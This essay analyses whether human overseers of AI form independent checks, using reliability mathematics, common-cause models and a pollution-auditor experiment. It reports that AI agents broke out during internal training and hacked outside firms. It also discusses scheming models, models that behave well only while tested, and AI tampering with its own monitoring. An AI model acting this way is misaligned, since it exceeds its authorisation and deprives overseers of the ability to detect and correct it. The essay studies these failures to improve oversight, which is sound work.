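# Judging whether human overseers of AI are independent checks

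## Who oversees AI, and what it means for overseers to be independent

Human overseers of AI are the people and institutions that watch how companies build and use AI systems and step in when something looks dangerous. They include company boards, outside testers, regulators, courts and the press. People who rely on several overseers usually expect one to catch a danger that another misses. How often that happens depends on what each overseer can see, what each can stop, and whether they tend to miss the same dangers.

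### A safety case that relied on ordinary oversight

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. This one dealt with the model's use inside the company and with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent three months reviewing it from outside the company, and described the review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

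DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human deceiver and a basic awareness of its own situation, and offered test results as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. It set the bar for stealth so high because it assumed that employees under "default oversight" cannot cause severe harm. If ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled human saboteurs, and the company watches its AI at least as closely as its staff, then a model would need the stealth of those saboteurs to evade oversight.

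The reviewers replied that this baseline was "asserted, not demonstrated". DeepMind had labelled its support for the premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither, only a short paragraph stating that oversight of employees had historically been enough. They also pointed out that the comparison holds only if ordinary oversight has prevented severe harm by insiders, companies in practice oversee AI at least as closely as people, and AI resembles people in the respects that matter to an overseer. DeepMind had established none of these conditions. As evidence against the first condition, they cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after erroneous code sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

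These counterexamples are weaker than they first look, because both were accidents and the harm was limited. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and neither case comes near DeepMind's description of severe harm in other work, "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They do show that a single harmful change can get through ordinary controls without skilled deception. The objection that evidence is missing does not depend on them, because DeepMind was responsible for supporting its premise. DeepMind had also listed several of the doubts itself, including that AI acts faster than people and that companies may save money by overseeing it less. The reviewers praised the document as unusually explicit and attributed its gaps to the state of the whole field. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on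 deployment or had meant it only as research.

They also found that DeepMind had not shown that its layers of oversight were independent of one another, so a single weakness might defeat several layers together. This finding applies beyond employees and AI. The premise that the overseers are human has also become dated. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (Jotautaitė, 2026), developers now oversee the agents they run internally mainly with AI monitors built from their own models.

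### The human checks and their powers

Here, a check is a person or body that others expect to notice a danger and to stop or report it. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for measures that prevent a failure before or during a system's operation, and "oversight" for governance and for finding and repairing failures. They add that oversight meant to prevent harm also requires control. The table lists noticing and stopping separately because they are different abilities.

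| Check | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Company board | What managers report, and whatever else directors ask for | Any project or release, by instructing or replacing executives |
| Outside evaluator (tests or audits a developer that does not own it) | The models, records and staff that the developer opens to it | Nothing directly; it can warn and, if its contract allows, publish |
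| Government testing institute | Models that developers submit, often before release | Usually nothing; it advises ministers and regulators |
| Regulator | Documents and answers that it can demand by law | Unlawful conduct within its territory, by orders and fines |
| Legislative committee | Witnesses and papers that it calls for | No single model; it can propose laws and put conditions on public money |
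| Expert or citizen committee | Published research and what developers volunteer | Nothing; it recommends |
| Court | Evidence that the parties bring, usually after harm | The conduct at issue in the case, by injunction or damages |
| Press and whistleblowers | What insiders know and will disclose | Nothing directly; publicity may move others to act |

Only the board, a regulator or a court can make a developer stop when its managers want to continue. Few boards are organised to do this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers on whether they had a board risk committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety. OpenAI and the Korean company Naver scored 90% each, and no other developer scored above 25%. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a trust that provides some oversight from outside its board.

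Regulators have barely begun to use their powers. In October 2026, Euronews reported on the first case of its kind under the European Union's AI law in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*. The case concerned AI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three other firms. By early December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal probes of the two companies could open that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. A fine may deter later incidents, but it comes too late to prevent the first.

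The remaining checks depend on someone else to act. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that different parties hold the abilities to build, check and stop AI systems, and that no structure connects them. They found no laboratory that had described who outside the company can stop anything. Their account of September 2026 includes two checks that could warn but not halt anything. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly concluded that the end of the OpenAI incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and said publicly that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that merely having overseers does not guarantee less risk and may create an illusion of control.

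### Two meanings of independence

A miss is a case where a check fails to act on a danger it exists to catch, whether or not the overseeing body saw the danger.

People who call an overseer independent usually mean that it has institutional independence, which means the body it oversees does not control its money, appointments or reporting. Anthropic uses the word this way in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), where it writes that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. NASA applies a similar standard to software that astronauts' lives depend on. A separate team, with its own managers and budget, checks the software.

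Two checks are independent in a different, statistical sense when a miss by one makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely. Only statistical independence justifies the hope that a second body will catch what the first missed, and a body can have the other kind of independence without it.

Suppose a charity funds one testing organisation and a government funds another. Neither takes money from developers, and the two never share findings. Of 100 dangerous models, 80 show the danger in the finished version, and both testers find it every time. The other 20 show it only earlier, while the company is training the model or using it internally. Both testers see only the finished version, so each misses these 20% of the dangerous models. If their misses were statistically independent, both would miss about 4 models in 100, which is 20% of 20%. Instead, both miss the same 20, so the second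 tester finds no dangerous model that the first missed.

This is correlated failure, in which checks miss the same cases more often than they would by chance. The common cause here, the one condition that makes several checks miss at once, is late access. The numbers are invented, but late access is a real problem. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, because its business is testing models and it has since announced a four-month pilot that places six of its staff inside OpenAI. But the timing of the incident supports its argument, since OpenAI's agents broke out during internal training and evaluations.

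A security team employed by the developer might read the training logs and find some of the 20 dangers that both outsiders miss. Although this team has no institutional independence, adding it could catch more dangers than adding a third outside tester with the same late access as the first two. Institutional independence does affect, however, whether the team would dare to report what it found.

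People who work separately can still make the same mistakes, even when they aren't paid by the same source and don't share the same limits on what they can see. The classic evidence is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, for which Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a missile-defence program in 1984. Students at two universities had written the versions from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Of the 27 versions, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of a million tests. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. Two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those tests eight versions failed. In the first analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. For example,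 the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and it extends to committees and regulators only by analogy. But the likely mechanism seems general: some parts of a problem are harder than others, and capable people make mistakes on the same parts. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) make the same point about audits of AI agents. They grade who controls an auditor separately from whether the auditor shares technical components with the system it audits, and they note that reviewers who share no component can still miss the same hard cases. So removing every common cause lowers the correlation between checks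 but may not bring it to zero.

Misses also differ in how much harm they do. A bounded failure is a miss whose harm is limited in size and time and can be repaired. Knight Capital's miss was bounded, at least for the world outside the firm, because the faulty orders stopped and the loss could be counted. A miss that lets an AI system tamper with its own monitoring has no such limit, since each later miss becomes more likely and harder to discover. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes a class of failures that look like ordinary operation and weaken the mechanisms that would have caught them. The paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common these failures are. A set of overseers that misses one danger in ten may be tolerable if every miss is bounded, but far too weak if one miss could do permanent harm.

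### Checks in parallel and checks in a chain

Checks work in parallel when any one of them can stop the danger alone. For example, if a board and a regulator can each block a release, the danger gets through only if both miss it. Adding a parallel check can only improve the odds of stopping a danger, but the size of the improvement depends on how often the checks miss the same dangers.

When oversight is a chain, every link has to work. For example, an evaluator reports a dangerous capability, a government institute assesses the report, and a regulator enforces a remedy. If each link works 90% of the time and the links fail independently, the whole chain works 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 of the time, or about 73%. A fourth such link would lower this to 66%. Correlated failure undermines parallel checks but does less harm in a chain. If all three links failed on exactly the same cases, the chain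 would still work 90% of the time, because the later links would fail only on cases the first had already missed.

Oversight has failed at different steps in practice. At OpenAI, the assessment came late. Engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The Swiss financial regulator failed at the last step. It had voiced concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Apollo Research sees a similar risk for evaluators who work inside AI companies, writing in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that their work may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

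Most oversight of AI combines the two arrangements. Several bodies watch in parallel, but few of them can stop anything, so they rely on the same final body to act on their warnings. Suppose five evaluators report to one regulator that acts on 90% of the warnings it should act on. The arrangement cannot stop more than 90% of dangers, however good or numerous the evaluators are, so counting them overstates the protection.

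Giving every check the power to stop would lead to more false alarms. If three bodies each wrongly object to 10% of safe models, independently of one another, and any one of them can block a release, they will block 27% of safe models. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, a study of NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle, Heimann (1993) built a theory of reliable organisations that counts both kinds of error, acting when one should not and failing to act when one should. Governments and companies that give few bodies the power to stop may be trying to avoid false alarms, but those few bodies then have to be very reliable.

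### The steps of an assessment

Someone who has to decide how much protection a set of overseers gives can proceed in this order.

1. State the danger: which system, in whose hands, could do what, and how bad it would be. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found no definition of severe harm in it and had to supply their own before they could begin.
2. List the checks that could act on that danger, with what each can see and stop, and mark which work in parallel and which form a chain. Rosenbacke and colleagues would accept a power to stop only if someone has used it or tested it under independent observation, or if its holder admits that neither has happened.
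3. Calculate how often all the parallel checks would miss together and how often each chain would break, first as if the misses were independent and then with some correlation.
4. Trace what the checks share. Money, careers, sources of fact, AI tools and political superiors are the main candidates, and each could be the common cause that makes the first calculation too hopeful.
5. Measure detection. An overseer's record of few failures is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed the failures, and soon enough to repair the harm.
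6. Judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, given whether the misses that get through would be bounded. A danger that nobody could reverse calls for much stronger evidence than one that a company could correct the following week.

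## Calculating the protection that several checks give

Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are statistically independent. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add nothing. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, used this example to ask how far AI developers can rely on defence in depth, the practice of using several protections so that one may hold when another fails.

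Dung and Mai compared seven technical safeguards, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, with seven conditions that could defeat them. They tentatively concluded that the safeguards share many of these weaknesses. Their paper doesn't cover human institutions, but the arithmetic applies equally to a board, an evaluator and a regulator. Its two answers differ by a factor of a billion, so anyone assessing a real set of checks has to work out where that set falls between them.

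In the formulas below, p is the share of dangers that one check misses and n is the number of checks. The checks work in parallel unless stated otherwise.

### The floor set by common causes

Nuclear engineers faced this problem with backup pumps and valves, which are supposed to work when the main ones fail. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling shared failures to a US reactor safety study of 1975. The simplest model splits each check's misses into two parts. A fraction β comes from a cause that makes every check miss at once. The remaining fraction, 1 − β, comes from causes peculiar to that check, which strike the checks independently. All n checks miss if the common cause strikes, which has probability βp, or if each of them happens to miss for its own reasons, which has probability ((1 − β)p)ⁿ. Adding the two gives:

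P(all miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The result is approximate because the sum counts twice the rare cases in which both things happen. With p = 0.1, the model gives these chances that every check misses:

| β | 1 check | 2 checks | 3 checks | 4 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.81% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 3.49% | 3.03% | 3.00% |

With three independent checks, one danger in a thousand gets through. If one miss in ten has a common cause (β = 0.1), about 11 in a thousand get through, and at β = 0.3 about 30 do. A fourth check would cut the risk tenfold if the checks were independent, but at β = 0.3 it barely changes the risk. The risk cannot fall below βp however many checks there are, because a common cause defeats all of them. Halving β from 0.3 to 0.15 would cut the risk with three checks to about 16 in a thousand, which adding more checks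 could not do.

The two testing organisations that saw only finished models had a β of 1, so the formula gives 20% whether there are two testers or twenty.

The model assumes that a common cause affects every check, but two bodies might share a funder while a third does not. If β is 0.3 for the pair and the third body misses dangers independently of both, the pair misses 3.49% of dangers, the third misses 10% of those, and about 0.35% get past all three. An assessor should therefore group the checks by shared cause before applying the formula.

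*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites an earlier study of machinery by Bourne and colleagues, who had data for values of β between 0.07 and 0.4. Their example was a three-channel system that works as long as two channels do and must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. Each channel could fail about 18 times in 1,000 if the channels failed independently, but only about 5 times with realistic common causes.

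Littlewood also doubted that β stays constant as the parts improve. Removing a component's own faults may leave the common ones untouched. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of dangers, 3% from a common cause and 7% for their own reasons, and better training halves the 7%. Each check now misses only 6.5%, but the common cause still accounts for 3%. β, the common cause's share of each check's misses, has therefore risen from 0.3 to 0.46, and the chance that all three miss is still about 3%. Littlewood found little hard evidence on how often this happens, and for human overseers there is even less reason to assume that training reduces both kinds of miss equally.

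### Some dangers are harder for everyone

Checks with no common cause can still fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. The proof assumes only that some inputs are harder to handle than others, and it also applies to overseers when some dangers are harder to catch than others.

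For a particular danger, let θ be the share of comparable checks that would miss it. θ is near 0 for an obvious danger and near 1 for one that nearly every check would miss. If we choose two of these checks at random, one missing that particular danger doesn't change the chance that the other misses it, so both miss it with probability θ².

Nobody knows in advance which danger will arise, so the next step is to average over all of them. Writing E for this average, one check misses with probability E[θ], which is p, and two miss together with probability E[θ²]. The variance of θ, a measure of how much difficulty varies from one danger to another, is by definition Var(θ) = E[θ²] − p². Rearranging gives:

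P(both miss) = p² + Var(θ)

The first term is the result for independent checks. The second cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every danger is equally hard to catch. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications, and it seems no more likely for dangers from AI. For example, a model that gives out weapon recipes on request is easier to catch than one that recognises when it is being tested and behaves well until the test ends.

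Suppose 90% of dangers are easy and a check misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and a check misses 82% of those. One check then misses 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 10% of dangers overall, as in the earlier examples. Two checks both miss a danger with probability 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² ≈ 6.8%, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. Three checks all miss it 5.5% of the time, compared with 0.1% under independence.

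Each check after the second lowers the risk a little here, and there is no fixed floor. But each one catches only 18% of the hard dangers that the others missed. It would take 24 such checks to bring the risk below one in a thousand, a level that three independent checks would reach.

In the same example, learning that the first check missed a danger raises the chance that the second will miss it too from 10% to about 68% (0.0676 ÷ 0.1). This is because a danger that the first check missed is probably a hard one. When analysts at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, assess a deficiency in one component, they similarly adjust the estimated probability of a common-cause failure among the redundant components it could have affected. Someone who learns that one evaluator missed a dangerous capability should likewise lower their confidence in the other evaluators who passed the same model.

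The effect can matter even when difficulty varies less than in this example. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail, and the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs. The programs' answers are combined by majority vote. If the programs failed independently, five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with this variation in difficulty it takes seventeen.

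Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ. The following year, Knight and Leveson published their test of 27 separately written programs, which failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Some pairs were far more closely linked than that average suggests. One program failed on 323 of the million tests, and a program written at a different university failed on all of them. By chance, the two would have shared fewer than one failure. The second program failed on 936 tests in all, so the first passed about two thirds of the tests that the second failed.

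About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. When they asked the programmers which parts of the task had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several faults that others had also made. Knight and Leveson also suggested that testing may have removed the unusual mistakes and left the common ones, so difficulty may not be the only reason for the shared faults. Similarly, if companies fix whatever any evaluator of their AI can easily find, the remaining dangers could be mostly ones that every evaluator finds hard to detect.

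Extra checks can still be worth adding. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out a less-cited result from the same experiment. When Knight and Leveson combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average trio was about ten times as reliable as the average single program, but some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs. An average gain across many possible sets of checks is therefore a reason to add checks, but only weak evidence of how well any particular set will work.

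All these programs were small. For a long time, such experiments were too expensive to repeat on a larger scale, but AI has made code cheap to produce. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with many versions of a program again.

### Choosing checks that find different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the checks come from one pool, so that the same dangers are hard for each of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. If checks A and B use different methods, each has its own miss rate for every danger, θA and θB, and the formula becomes:

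P(both miss) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov, is positive when dangers that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative when they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the two checks together miss fewer dangers than independent checks with the same individual miss rates would.

The table compares four possible second checks. It uses the same mix of dangers as before, 90% easy and 10% hard. The first check misses 2% of the easy dangers and 82% of the hard ones.

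| Second check | Misses of easy dangers | Misses of hard dangers | Its overall miss rate | Both checks miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same method as the first | 2% | 82% | 10% | 6.8% |
| Equally good at both kinds | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Best where the first is worst | 11% | 1% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Equally poor at both kinds | 30% | 30% | 30% | 3.0% |

The last row is the most useful for someone choosing overseers. The second check misses 30% of all dangers, three times as many as the first. Yet adding it leaves less than half the risk that would remain after adding another check just like the first. An assessor who ranks candidate overseers by their individual records would choose the wrong one. Dung and Mai reach the same conclusion about research on technical safeguards. They would often prioritize a less reliable technique over a better one that fails in the same conditions as existing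 techniques.

A negative covariance is hard to establish in practice. Littlewood and colleagues recount that Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of experimental data. It was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in an experiment in which researchers had planted errors in programs. Littlewood and colleagues called the second case rather contrived, and they saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

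The more modest result is safer to use. Any two different methods are usually prone to fail on somewhat different cases, and if they are equally good on average, using both will then work better than using one twice. Littlewood and Miller also found a rule for dividing parallel checks among a few equally good methods. With five checks and three methods, for example, using two methods twice and the third once is better than using one method three times and the others once each. No such simple rule holds for committees that decide by majority, and mixing methods can even make their results worse.

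### Combining estimates and votes

Overseers sometimes pool their opinions instead of acting separately, for example when a panel of experts estimates how likely it is that a new model could help someone build a weapon. The usual argument for asking several experts is that their errors cancel out, which happens only to the extent that the errors differ.

Suppose n experts are equally good, so that their errors all have the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. If m experts made independent errors, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of opinions:

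m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, m approaches an upper limit of 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, three experts are worth 1.5 independent ones, ten are worth 1.8, and an unlimited number would be worth only two. Clemen and Winkler (1985) called such upper bounds "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. When Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) revisited the result in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, they summarized it as showing that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

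Measured correlations between experts are often higher than 0.5. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) collects several. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Studies in medicine found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79, and studies of economic models found 0.82 to 0.96. By the formula, a correlation of 0.60 makes the thirteen people at *Time* equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters.

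That figure is probably too pessimistic. The formula needs the correlation between experts' errors, but their forecasts can also agree because the experts are right. Anyone who measures agreement among AI evaluators has the same problem, and has to compare the evaluators' judgements with what later turned out to be true. Broomell and Budescu's model suggests looking for a cause of agreement in the information that experts use. In the model, correlation between the pieces of information is central to how far the experts' judgements agree, even if they weigh that information differently.

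The effective number, m, describes how precise an average is, not how likely several parallel checks are to all miss a danger, so an assessor should not substitute m for n in the formulas for joint misses.

Correlated errors also weaken the protection that voting gives. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided that each member is more likely than not to be right and their errors are independent. Three such members who are each wrong 10% of the time would produce a wrong majority only 2.8% of the time. But if each member is wrong about 2% of easy cases and 82% of hard ones, as in the earlier example, the majority of three is wrong 9.3% of the time, and the majority of five 9.6%. A very large committee would be right about every easy case and wrong about every hard one, because voting amplifies whatever most members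 believe about a case. It would be wrong 10% of the time, no better than a single member. Eckhardt and Lee likewise found that adding programs to a voting system can make it less reliable if some inputs cause more than half of the programs to fail. A rule that lets any one member raise an alarm would do better on the hard cases but produce more false alarms.

### When an added check changes how people behave

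So far we have treated p as a fixed property of each check. A pump's performance doesn't drop because there is another pump, but officials might work less hard when other officials are also checking.

Martin Landau made the classic case for overlapping agencies in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He drew on engineering to argue that duplication, which reformers of American government tended to treat as waste, protects the public, because a government that gives a task to only one agency fails at that task whenever the agency fails. When agencies overlap and fail independently, the chance that they all fail shrinks rapidly with each one added.

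In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003), Michael Ting questioned the engineering comparison. In his mathematical model, officials choose how much effort to make, and each may leave the work to the others. If the officials' aims differ from those of the politician who appoints them, a second agency can help the politician get the job done. But if one agency already shares the politician's aims, adding another can make both work less, and together they may achieve less than the first would have alone.

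Scott Sagan raised similar doubts about guarding nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He argued that guards may relax when they know others are on duty, and that managers who feel well protected may take more risks. He also warned that extra guards can create a common cause of failure, since each one might help a thief from the inside.

Suppose one attentive check misses 10% of dangers. A second check is then added, both relax, and each now misses 30%. If they miss independently, both miss 9% of dangers, so the second check still helps slightly. If β is 0.3, both miss 13.4%, and the public was safer with one check. A third equally relaxed check would bring the figure back to about 10%. Correlation and reduced effort are therefore worse together, because correlation removes the extra protection that could have made up for the reduced effort.

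Extra risk-taking increases the number of dangers, which the miss rate does not measure. Suppose new checks cut the share of dangerous releases that get through from 10% to 3%, but the company, trusting the checks, attempts four times as many dangerous releases. If it previously attempted 100, 10 got through. Now it attempts 400, and 12 get through.

Landau's arithmetic is sound, and his argument is strongest where overseers cannot easily see or rely on each other's work. Ting's and Sagan's objections show that redundancy can backfire, but not how often. An assessor can look for signs that it has backfired in a particular case, such as a regulator cutting its own testing after a government institute began to test the same models, or a company citing outside reviews as a reason to release sooner. If there is evidence of either, the assessor should raise p, or the number of dangers, before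 using the formulas.

### Choosing β when data are thin

For most sets of human overseers, nobody has measured β. The values from 0.07 to 0.4 come from machinery, and Littlewood described the data behind such calculations as scanty. These values can serve as a starting point, but β for regulators or evaluators could fall outside that range.

The most direct evidence about β is a list of dangers that one check is known to have missed, noting which ones the other checks missed for the same reason. Such lists are usually short. If a check has ten known misses and three came from a cause it shares with the others, the best estimate of β is 0.3, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.65. With p = 0.1 and three checks, the chance that all of them miss could then be between 0.8% and 6.5%. Even if none of the ten misses had a shared cause, β could plausibly be as high as 0.26. The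 list also leaves out dangers that nobody noticed, which are the ones most likely to have been missed for a shared reason. An assessor can sometimes estimate their number from the overlap between what different checks find.

A clean record is less reassuring than people tend to expect. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a safety system must handle about 4,600 demands without a failure before we can be 99% confident that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. By the same reasoning, a set of overseers must catch about 460 dangers in a row before we can be 99% confident that they jointly miss less than 1% of dangers. Few overseers of AI will face that many serious dangers.

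When records are too short, the assessor has to ask people to estimate β. In *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) found that training in an estimation method can improve people's estimates of correlations somewhat, and that averaging the results of several methods can also help. A later paper, *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, reports that adding experts generally improves such estimates much more than adding methods, and that averaging only the estimates of experts who do well individually improves them most. These experts can share mistakes too, so it makes sense to include someone from outside the field.

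Estimating a separate correlation for every pair of overseers can do harm when there are few data, even though it looks more rigorous. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* discusses why simple ways of combining forecasts often work well in practice even though they ignore correlation. One explanation is that estimating skill and correlation from small samples introduces errors. That research is about weighting forecasts, where a poor correlation estimate can be worse than none. In a safety assessment, however, ignoring positive correlation always makes a set of checks look better than it is. Using one value of β for each group of checks, with a range around it, is a reasonable compromise.

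Partial knowledge of which dangers are hard to catch can narrow the range of possible joint miss rates. Bishop and Strigini study this problem for software in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*. Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives a simple bound. If at most a share M of comparable checks would miss any given danger, θ² cannot exceed M × θ, so two checks miss together at most M × p of the time. With p = 0.1 and good evidence that at most half of the evaluators would miss any given danger, the joint miss rate is at most 5%. Without such evidence, M has to be 1, and the worst case is 10%, the same as with one check.

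β is a summary, so a value fitted to one number of checks may not hold for another. In the example of easy and hard dangers, two checks both miss 6.8% of the time, which matches a β of about 0.66. Using that β for three checks gives a joint miss rate of 6.6%, but the true rate is 5.5%. Here the error overstates the risk, and it is small compared with the uncertainty about β.

An assessor should report a range rather than a single figure such as "3% of dangers get through", because the same three checks could let through 0.1% or 6%, depending on β, which nobody has measured. For safety-critical systems, Littlewood advises allowing only conservative assumptions when nobody can measure the dependence, which means basing the decision on the upper end of the range. Suppose the range is 1% to 6%. If the people responsible could accept 10%, they do not need to know β more precisely. If they could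 accept only 0.5%, the checks are inadequate even at the lower end of the range, and more research into β would not change that. If their limit is 3%, the decision depends on β, so it is worth spending time to find out what the checks share.

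## Checking who pays the overseers

Funding is a good first place to look for what checks share, because contracts and grants leave records. The most worrying arrangement is when a company chooses and pays its own overseer. Any overseer hired on those terms loses work by being strict. This pushes them all toward leniency, so their misses are correlated even if they never meet.

### Why a paid overseer leans

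Suppose a developer must hire an outside firm to certify its models. Let V be the profit the firm expects from the developer's future business, and q the amount by which a strict report raises the chance of losing it. Let L be what the firm would lose if someone exposed a lenient report, and d the chance of that exposure. A firm that cared only about money would report strictly when:

qV < dL

If V is $10 million and q is 40%, being strict costs the firm $4 million on average. If L is $20 million and d is 5%, being lenient costs it $1 million on average, so the firm does better by being lenient.

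The value of q varies with the danger. A developer is unlikely to dismiss a firm over a fault that takes a day to fix, but it might over a finding that delays a release for months. Every paid firm therefore has the least incentive to report dangers that are expensive to fix. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ is high for those dangers even if the firms use different methods.

Letting the developer choose its overseer adds a second problem. Suppose five licensed firms miss 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30% of dangers. If a regulator assigned them at random, the average miss rate would be 16%. A developer that wants an easy report will pick the firm that misses 30%, which gives the other four a reason to become more lenient.

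Overseers can also be biased without intending it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Such an auditor might interpret a doubtful figure in the client's favour and sincerely believe that interpretation. Heavier penalties should deter auditors who lie on purpose, but they have less effect on those who don't expect to be wrong. If the bias is unconscious, removing the auditor's stake in the client's interests is a more promising remedy.

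### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when companies stop hiring and paying their own auditors. Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the state regulator a yearly pollution audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the work cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

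The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Of these, 240 carried on as before. The other 233, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
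- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated measurements at a sample of plants from both groups. The table compares their results with the auditors' reports for eight pollutants.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the new rules |
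|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Ordinary auditors therefore falsely passed about 29 of every 100 readings, and the new rules cut that figure by about 80%. Only 44 of every 100 readings at the ordinary plants broke the limit, so their auditors missed roughly two thirds of violations. Auditors under the new rules missed about one in seven.

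Auditors may not be to blame for the whole gap, because plants knew the audit dates in advance and could have run more cleanly on the day. But plants under the new rules also knew the dates, and their gap was small. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new rules, so better auditors don't explain the change either.

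False reporting fell under the new rules but did not disappear. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors under the new rules reported 39% of readings just inside the limit, while the colleges found 14% there. Ordinary auditors reported 73% in that range, while the colleges found 19%.

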